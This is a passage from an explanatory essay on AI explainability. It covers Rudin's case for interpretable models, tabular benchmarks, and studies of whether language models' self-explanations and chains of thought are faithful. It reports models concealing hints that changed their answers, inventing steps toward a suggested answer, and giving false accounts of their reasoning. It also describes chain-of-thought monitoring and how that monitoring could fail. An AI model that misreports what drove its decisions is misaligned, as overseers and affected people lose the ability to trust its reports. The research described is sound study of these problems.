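3. Interpretable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.

If all three are true, a bank that replaces its opaque model gives up little or no accuracy and gets explanations it can rely on.

**Post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful.** Rudin's main argument for this rests largely on defining an "explanation" as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original the other 10%, and a user may not know when.

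Even an imitation that agrees almost perfectly with the original model might use different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Race could have improved the journalists' imitation without being a factor in COMPAS. Rudin would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

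The argument from definition works only against an explanation that is supposed to stand in for the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The program stopped when it found that her income was not steady" leaves out most of the loan rule but is completely faithful.

Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations may leave out the part people need. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not why it would assign one label rather than the other. The premise is therefore true of imitations and of many methods in use, but not of every possible post-hoc account.

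Rudin argues, mostly on practical grounds, that high-stakes decisions need faithful explanations. A judge often has to combine the score from a tool like COMPAS with information that is not in the database. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They could see it if the model were transparent. Developers who pair an opaque model with an unreliable explanation also have to troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it.

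Rudin also points to typing errors in COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). But this is an objection to long questionnaires, since a published formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a better example of the harm secrecy can do than of the harm done by complexity.

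In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that in medicine, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. The argument is persuasive when a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and the tests resemble the conditions in which doctors will use the system.

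Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Such a network could do well in tests and fail at a hospital with different machines. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault. This is a significant concession, because it means that an imperfect explanation can be better than none. The claim may be too optimistic, given what Adebayo and Muelly later found about faults that nobody is looking for.

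**Interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black-box models.** Much of the argument's practical force depends on this premise, because without it a bank would have to weigh better reasons for its decisions against more mistakes. Rudin makes the claim mainly about structured data with meaningful factors, such as a table of incomes and debts, and calls a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for such data.

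The best-known example is a three-rule alternative to COMPAS. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

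Anyone can check a prediction from these rules and object to it. For example, the prediction for a man with two prior offences changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 24th birthday, which seems arbitrary. A defendant's lawyer could point this out in court, but could not do the same with a secret score.

The comparison is a weaker test of the premise than it looks, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Matching it does not show that three rules can match the best opaque model that machine learning could produce. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) makes a more useful comparison with data from the same county. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A simple model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, and a more flexible, opaque model did no better. This supports Rudin's view for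 recidivism, perhaps because the available data contain so little information about who will be arrested that a complicated model can learn nothing more from them.

Rudin also gives an example closer to the loan case, a 2018 FICO contest that required entrants to build a black-box model predicting who would fail to repay credit, and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

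Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models may often exist. The argument relies on what statisticians call the *Rashomon set*, all the models that come close to the best accuracy on a given dataset. Because data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though Rudin accepts that it may be hard to find. But models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, so a bank may refuse some applicants partly because of which of several good models it happened to pick.

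### What recent comparisons show about accuracy

Researchers still disagree about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A January 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says that more accurate models are generally less interpretable. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) reports no strict trade-off for tabular data. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different models, since they use "interpretable" for everything from a short formula to fairly elaborate software.

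The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one of the more elaborate kinds. It learns a separate curve for each factor, sometimes adds a term for a pair of factors, and sums the results. A loan officer could use the debt curve to see how much any level of debt adds to or subtracts from the score. Eisenberg and colleagues include EBMs and the simpler logistic regression in a large comparison from October 2026. The opaque models include CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICLv2, a *tabular foundation model*. This is a large network trained in advance to read a table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. The table below gives the models' average accuracy on four collections of datasets.

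| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ (interpretable in part) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

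CatBoost is the kind of opaque model that a bank might have considered when Rudin was writing. The EBM nearly matches it on two collections and is one or two percentage points behind on the others. The EBM is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2, which would mean 140 to 510 extra mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions. Rudin's premise has become harder to defend because the opaque models have improved.

The gap could be different at a real bank. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows per dataset, and a large lender has far more records. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets, found that foundation models were especially strong on small datasets, so the row limit probably favours TabICLv2.

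*TabArena*, which included larger datasets, nevertheless found a clear gap. It rates models by how often they beat one another, using the Elo scale from chess. The best model, a neural network, scored 1569, the best EBM 1292 and the best linear model 919. With these ratings, the neural network should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. A win may be tiny, however, so the benchmark also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. By that measure the EBM was clearly behind, but not hopelessly. The best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than the top-rated network's.

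In some fields, interpretable models predict almost as well as opaque ones. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) found that interpretable models came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of the best opaque ones on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. This held even for models that used only 2.2% of the available patient data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

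Averages like these can hide large failures. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score with a maximum of 1. On three of them, logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, another opaque model made of many trees. On three others it was more than 0.4 behind, and on one of these it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so the low score reflects a limit of logistic regression, not of interpretable models in general.

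*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets to find a way to tell in advance which would suit a given dataset. For predicting a number, the ranking was fairly stable, with EBMs near the top. For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, there was no stable ranking, and the measured characteristics of a dataset gave no useful guidance, so a bank would have to try several methods. Models designed to be as small as possible also took much longer to train.

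Rudin's weaker policy proposal would require, roughly, that organisations introducing opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The stronger proposal would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A neural network that gives the same eight answers as the loan rule would fail that test, because the bank could use the rule instead.

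Benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they cannot measure how much interpretability helps people improve the data. Rudin argues that in practice people make such improvements after seeing what a model has done with the data. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, but being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and then make much better predictions.

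Some of the most accurate "interpretable" models are only partly interpretable. TICL³ comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2, but it uses TabICLv2 to choose the similar past cases and to supply the predictions its formula is fitted to reproduce. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that even a factor with a coefficient of zero in that formula may influence the result through these earlier steps. An applicant could understand the final formula and still not know why the model used it for her.

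So the premise holds, with qualifications, for data in tables. A good interpretable model usually comes within a few points of the best opaque one and sometimes matches it, but the simplest models often fall further behind. There is much less evidence for other kinds of data. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Nobody has built an interpretable language model that matches the leading ones, and Gao and colleagues doubt that theirs ever will.

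### Can an unfaithful explanation still be a good one?

People will go on using post-hoc explanations where an opaque model is better, and the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that this can be reasonable. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Fleisher responds to what he calls the rationalization objection, the charge that these methods offer mere rationalisations because the explaining model works quite differently from the original. He answers that scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other, yet it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher thinks a method like LIME can likewise give people real understanding of a model by leaving out or distorting what matters less.

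This is a good reply to the idea that an explanation is worthless if it departs at all from the original model. The LIME formula for the loan rule is an idealisation in this sense, since it replaces the rule's "and" and "or" with addition. Someone who remembers only that income counts most, and that debt and missed payments count equally, has still learned something true about the rule.

It is not a defence of every post-hoc explanation, because whether a distortion is harmless depends on what someone wants to know. The addition is harmless to an officer who only wants to predict the bank's decisions, but it would mislead an applicant with an unsteady income and a clean payment record, who might pay off her debt to raise her score and find that this made no difference. If ProPublica's linear model included race when COMPAS had not used it, then it distorted what its readers wanted to know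 about.

Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, such as at very high pressure, because they can compare it with measurements of real gases. A bank can compare a LIME explanation with its model's outputs, and that would catch some mistakes. It would miss the one in the loan letter, because the stated reason fits the output perfectly even though the program never read that factor.

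## When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a large language model that reads each application and replies "approve" or "refuse". If the loan officer wants to know why the model refused the applicant, they can ask it. The model's statement of why it gave an answer is a *self-explanation*. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*.

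The model produces either text as it produces everything else, by predicting one token after another. Nothing in this process guarantees that the text describes what led to the answer, even if it reads like a person's honest account of a decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model explains a prediction without access to information about how it made that prediction, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Asking for an explanation may also affect the decision. A bank that asks the model for a decision with reasons might refuse an applicant it would have approved if it had asked for the decision alone.

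Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input. It may still leave out other factors that influenced the answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used separate routes to work out the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

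Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from the method it uses because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do the sums without such a guide. If so, the mismatch does not require any intention to deceive.

In ISO/IEC's terms, the school method is a justification. It leads to 95, and anyone can check it, but the researchers found no sign that it was the model's rationale. They cannot rule out that the model also carried the 1 somewhere, because their technique captures only part of the computation.

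The same article compares the model's chains of thought with what the researchers saw happening inside it. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A reader who saw only the text could not have told these cases apart.

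### Asking a model about its own reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, compared the two kinds of text directly. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then edited the model's chain of thought to include a reason for omitting that item, as if the model had written it. The reasons ranged from outrageous ones, such as a hatred of humans, to mild ones, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name.

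Without an inserted reason, all three models tested included the expected item more than 99% of the time. Inserting a reason lowered that rate by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the written reasoning affected the answers.

The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The table gives the percentage of replies that acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Model | Outrageous reason | Mild reason |
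|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The other replies typically gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The test is artificial because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence themselves. But it suggests that a loan officer who can see the chain of thought should read it rather than rely on asking the model afterwards.

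### The hint experiment

It is harder to test whether a chain of thought is itself faithful, because researchers usually don't know what influenced an answer. They can get round this by planting an influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical version on 12 models whose parameters are public:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be a claim that a Stanford professor favours C, or an answer key in the text around the question.
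3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches from B to C and gives scientific reasons for C without mentioning the professor, its reasoning leaves out what caused the switch.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

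Young's own figures are much higher. Across 10,276 changed answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that it scored higher because the new hints were more explicit and the new test counted more things as an acknowledgement, and that the model may also have changed.

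The last of these matters a lot, because researchers usually have another language model do step 4. Young judged the same answers in two ways and got 69.7% overall with the first and 82.6% with the second. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on a rerun of the experiment at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the same problem. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to Anthropic's published figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as far more faithful. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

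In Young's study, how often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with how often it acknowledged hints.

Most users would see even fewer acknowledgements, because they read only the final answer. A rough keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so an applicant who received only that model's final answer would have learned nothing about the hint.

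### Results from newer models

In documents published with its 2025 models, Anthropic said that newer Claude models rarely used such hints, which would make the experiment uninformative. The Redwood post disputes this. All thirty models it covers, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, followed wrong hints at least some of the time. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often but rarely mentioned them. However, companies release only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, and a summary might have left out a mention of the hint.

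All thirty models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct than when it was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 when the researchers left out questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without a hint. Experiments that use only wrong hints may therefore overestimate how faithfully chains of thought report helpful influences.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models in October 2026, with 60 questions for each. It measured how often a model chose an answer suggested by a hint without acknowledging the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

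In practice, an influence may be less obvious than a sentence next to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The test was whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences, which is stricter than looking for any mention of them. Every model recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did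 not reliably make them record it more often.

A bank's model would probably get much of its information this way, by using tools to read statements and letters. If it inferred that an applicant was born abroad and treated them less favourably as a result, the bank would have little reason, given these findings, to expect the model's reasoning to mention this.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text has to leave out much of what goes on in a network. They found that chains of thought that failed the hint test were often rated faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. An incomplete account can still be true, but if it leaves out the influence of place of birth, an auditor looking for that influence won't find it.

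### Testing the factors that a model cites

A real loan application contains no planted hint, so the bank would need some other way to check the reasons its model gives. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, worked at the bank BNY and tested the factors that models themselves cite. They used two tasks, with 100 invented cases of each:

- Choose one of 13 financial advisers for a client, based on 18 factors such as age and wealth.
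- Rate the risk of a message to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each message combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data.

The model had to give its decision and then name, in order, the three factors that most influenced it. It chose them from a fixed list because the cited factors varied much more between runs when models used their own wording. It was also told to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome, and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome.

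The researchers then calculated two scores for each factor, running the model three times for each:

- The **necessity score** is the share of runs in which the decision changes when the researchers change only that factor. For the advisers, they swapped in the most different value available, such as the opposite end of the age scale. For the messages, they deleted the risky passage.
- The **sufficiency score** is the share of runs in which the decision stays the same when they keep that factor and remove the others. For the advisers, they marked the other 17 factors as unknown. For the messages, they deleted the other risky passages but kept the ordinary request.

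The two scores can differ sharply. Under the loan rule, each of the refused applicant's three factors has a necessity score of 0, because changing only one of them would not get her the loan. However, her unsteady income has a sufficiency score of 1.

If a model's explanation is accurate, the factors it ranks higher should have higher scores. The table shows how well the model's ranking agreed with the order of the scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed.

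| Model | Adviser: necessity | Adviser: sufficiency | Message risk: necessity | Message risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
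| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Every value is positive, so the rankings contain some information, but most are far from 1. No model did best throughout. Four of the eight models Pawar and colleagues count are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning. Counting GPT-5.4 once lowers the average for adviser sufficiency to 0.30 and barely changes the other three averages.

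The models also left out factors that mattered. In the adviser task, at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest of the three cited factors in 57.6% of cases for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. In the message task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The adviser figures are high partly because the best of 15 uncited factors has a good chance of outscoring the worst of three cited ones, especially when each score comes from only three runs. A message had at most four risky passages, so there was little to omit.

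Even when compared as a set, the three factors the model cited in the adviser task had an average necessity score of 0.584, only slightly above the 0.561 average for the three highest-scoring factors it did not cite. The model's first choice was usually strong, averaging 0.731, but its third averaged only 0.482.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. The share of adviser cases in which it omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. More reasoning did not steadily improve its ranking of the factors it cited.

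The study has several limits, most of which Pawar and colleagues acknowledge. It used invented cases and only two tasks, and it did not test whether the explanations helped anyone. The scores record whether a decision changed but not by how much, so a one-point difference in risk counts as much as a four-point one. The scores also depend on how much the researchers change a factor, since replacing it with a similar value produced lower necessity scores. Like LIME, the method cannot show how a model reached its decision. As the loan example shows, changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter only in combination.

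Two other tests gave more encouraging results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether self-explanations help other models predict what a model will do when the input changes. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across all the models tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

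These results are compatible with the hint experiments, since a self-explanation can help people predict most decisions and still leave out a factor.

### When a model has to write its reasoning

A good reply to the hint experiments is that following a simple hint takes no reasoning. A model can copy an answer from a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. If a task is too hard for the model to do internally, it has to write down intermediate steps, which people can then read.

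*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what a model had written so far with the answer researchers could already predict from its internal state. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could predict the final answer almost from the start, well before the text gave any sign of it. On harder questions, the answer emerged in the internal state and in the text at about the same rate, which suggests that the written steps contributed to the answer.

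METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea with maths problems too hard for the models to solve. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, and some clues were puzzles that the models could not solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three with plausibly unfaithful reasoning.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. The reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. In one of METR's examples, the model falsely says in its chain of thought that the clue came from a dream, then does the sum correctly, and the reasoning passes. Under a stricter definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

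But someone monitoring a model may not need it to be truthful about where its answer came from. METR also had a second model read each problem and the first model's reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases with no clue. It did almost as well with clues so simple that using them required no written reasoning.

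METR tested only three models, but Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their eleven. Their harder hints were small puzzles. For example, a hint might set X to 23 and D to 3, and give the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A, 1 for B and so on. The remainder is 2, so the hint points to option C. GPT-5.5's unacknowledged use of hints fell from 38 percentage points above the baseline with simple hints to 5 points above it with puzzles. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although it was given a different kind of puzzle. *Unspoken Hints* also reports that models often mentioned hints in the form of equations but tended to use plain answers without mentioning them.

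These results do not prove that the models were unable to use the harder hints silently. They may have been less willing to follow a wrong hint once they had to work it out in writing. Models also differ in what they can do without writing. Most of them needed written reasoning for puzzles based on multiplying large numbers, but it made little difference to Claude Opus 4.8. A bank therefore could not assume that the results of testing one model would apply to its successor.

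Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out their working even when they could have managed without it. This helps people who read chains of thought today, but it is less dependable than if the task required written working. They warn that the habit could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor that penalised what it wrote.

The reply is therefore strongest for tasks that take a lot of working out, such as a long calculation or a complicated plan. It is much less useful to the refused applicant. A model can treat a foreign place of birth as a bad sign without writing anything down, just as it can follow a professor's suggestion without doing so. Even if her finances were so complicated that the model had to write out pages of reasoning, every step could be accurate and her place of birth could still have changed the decision. To check, the bank would have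 to change that one fact in her application and run the model again.

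## When a model's behaviour counts as explainable

A bank can change one fact in an application and run its model again to see whether that fact decided the result. If it could do this for every fact, it would know a good deal about the model's behaviour, even if nobody there could follow how the model worked. Whether that would make the behaviour explainable depends on the standard, and three published standards differ.

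### Three standards

ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary for the whole field of AI, groups explainability with other aspects of trustworthiness, separately from predictability and transparency. According to the telecoms company Orange, it defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Read literally, this definition excludes the loan rule. Anyone could understand the rule in a minute, but it outputs only "approve" or "refuse", so it expresses no factors.

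The 2025 specification, TS 6254, avoids this problem because it requires only that a given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. In a note, ISO/IEC say that explainability methods include ones that help people reach an interpretation themselves, so publishing the loan rule would be enough. But the specification also accepts justifications, which fits badly with one purpose of explainability in ISO/IEC's draft, to make sure that a system decided for the right reasons.

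Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, started from the explanations that American law already requires of people. They were a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, and they found that the law varies a lot in when it requires an explanation but is fairly consistent about the content. People usually want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. The group concluded that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input decided or influenced the output. They also put this another way, as a requirement to answer at least one of three questions:

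- **What were the main factors in the decision?** The answer helps people check that a decision-maker used the factors it should have used, such as a child's interests in a custody case, and no forbidden ones.
- **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** For the refused applicant, the answer is no for each of her three factors taken alone.
- **Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?** A bank may properly rely on income, for example, but not to different degrees in similar cases.

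These two versions are not equivalent. The bank could tell the applicant only that a lower debt would not have changed its decision. That would truthfully answer one of the questions, but she would not learn that her income mattered. The general principle is more demanding, at least if the observer may choose the input. The bank would then also have to answer questions about place of birth, and a list of main factors would not be enough unless it covered everything that had an effect.

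### Four conditions

The standards suggest that an adequate explanation should be faithful, let people predict which changes would alter the output, and be understandable to its audience. It also seems necessary for the explanation to make clear where it stops holding, but none of the three definitions includes this condition.

Faithfulness matters because a company can use a false explanation to hide what its model relied on, as the bank did when it cited debts to hide its use of place of birth. A company can even automate this deception. Orange reports that the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan have shown how a company can build a second model that reaches the same decision on respectable grounds, then explain that model instead.

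A faithful explanation can still be useless for prediction. "The bank considered your income, debt and payment record" may be true of every applicant, approved or refused, and none of them can learn from it what would have changed the decision.

The best test of whether people can follow an explanation is what they can do with it, such as predicting the decision on a new case. How much they trust it is a poor guide. Orange cites studies in which people risked trusting a system too much when its explanation matched their beliefs, and distrusting it when the explanation did not.

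An explanation needs to state its limits because a statement that is true of one case can easily be false of another. An applicant who hears only that "low debt helps" cannot tell whether it helps them.

### Hard cases

**An opaque model with a reliable list of factors.** Suppose the bank tests the neural network that gives the same eight answers as the loan rule, and reports that income matters most, followed by debt and missed payments equally. This report meets the 2022 definition and answers the question about main factors. But the same list would fit a different rule that requires a steady income OR (low debt AND no missed payments). Under both rules, changing the income answer changes the decision in six of the eight cases, and changing either of the other answers changes it in two. Yet an applicant with low debt, no missed payments and an unsteady income would get the loan only under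 the second rule.

The list is therefore not enough for prediction until the bank adds how the factors combine. With three factors, the bank can learn this by trying every combination. A hundred yes-or-no factors would have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the bank could test only a sample and would have to say which kinds of applicant the sample covered.

**A readable formula with meaningless inputs.** The supplier's formula, 3*a* − 2*b* + *c*, gave an applicant a score of 2 when she needed more than 4. If *a* had been 2 instead of 1, she would have scored 5 and got the loan. This explanation is faithful, predicts the effect of a change exactly, and answers one of the three questions from 2017. She still cannot understand why the bank refused her, because she does not know what *a* is. The supplier's staff do know, so under TS 6254 the refusal is explainable to them but not to her. The 2022 definition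 is less helpful, because it refers to "humans" without specifying which ones.

Suppose the bank records 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and keeps a lookup table with a decision for every combination, which makes 1,073,741,824 rows. A computer can immediately find any applicant's row and the 30 rows that differ from it by one fact. The loan officer can then tell any applicant exactly which single changes would have altered the decision.

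Whether anyone can explain the table as a whole depends on how the bank filled it in. If the bank applied the loan rule and ignored the other 27 facts, one sentence explains all billion rows, although somebody would have to discover that sentence. If it tossed a coin for each row, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the table itself. Each decision would then be easy to look up and compare with its neighbours, but the only reason for the decision would be that the table lists it. A table filled in this way can pass the 2017 test for every decision even though its general behaviour can't be explained.

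Suppose the bank has money for one more loan, two applicants with identical answers qualify, and the program picks one at random. No factor distinguishes the two, so a standard based on important factors cannot be applied to the choice between them. The bank can explain why both applicants were in the draw and state that each had a one-in-two chance, but it can give no further reason for the result.

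Programs usually draw *pseudo-random* numbers, which a formula calculates from a starting value, so a developer might be able to trace the result of a draw back to that value. This would help the developer check that the draw worked properly, but it would tell the losing applicant nothing useful. Language models also usually choose their tokens partly at random. If a bank's language model would refuse the same application six times in ten, an explanation that makes the refusal sound inevitable is misleading.

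### Explainability and interpretability without each other

The neural network with eight tested answers shows that a model's behaviour can be explainable even if the model is not interpretable. The bank can give an applicant the full rule, which is correct for every possible case, without understanding any of the network's parameters.

A system can contain an intrinsically interpretable model and still not be explainable. ISO/IEC define explainability as a property of an AI *system* and intrinsic interpretability as a property of a *model*, which may be only one part of a system. Suppose a bank uses an interpretable loan rule but relies on an opaque network to read bank statements and decide whether an income is steady. An applicant has twelve regular monthly payments, but the network classes her income as unsteady and the rule refuses her. The bank can show her how the rule led to the refusal,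 but nobody can tell her why her income counted as unsteady, which is what she wants to know.

### A proof that complete explanations can't always be short

So far the difficult cases have had particular causes, such as missing labels or a coin toss. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove something more general. They show that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions at once:

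- **The task is complex.** Producing the right output from the input takes a long program, even when someone has found the shortest one that works. The length of this shortest program is called the output's *Kolmogorov complexity*.
- **The AI performs well.** It gives the right output a high probability.
- **The explanation is interpretable.** This is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. A short explanation may still be unintelligible, but nobody can take in one that is millions of pages long.
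- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program could calculate from it the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wanted.

Their "completely faithful" is much stricter than the ordinary sense of "faithful", because the explanation has to leave nothing out. A model's code and parameters together meet this requirement, but they are far too long to read. The parameters of a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, take up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading nonstop gets through about 4 billion bits a year.

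The main step of the proof turns an explanation into a program:

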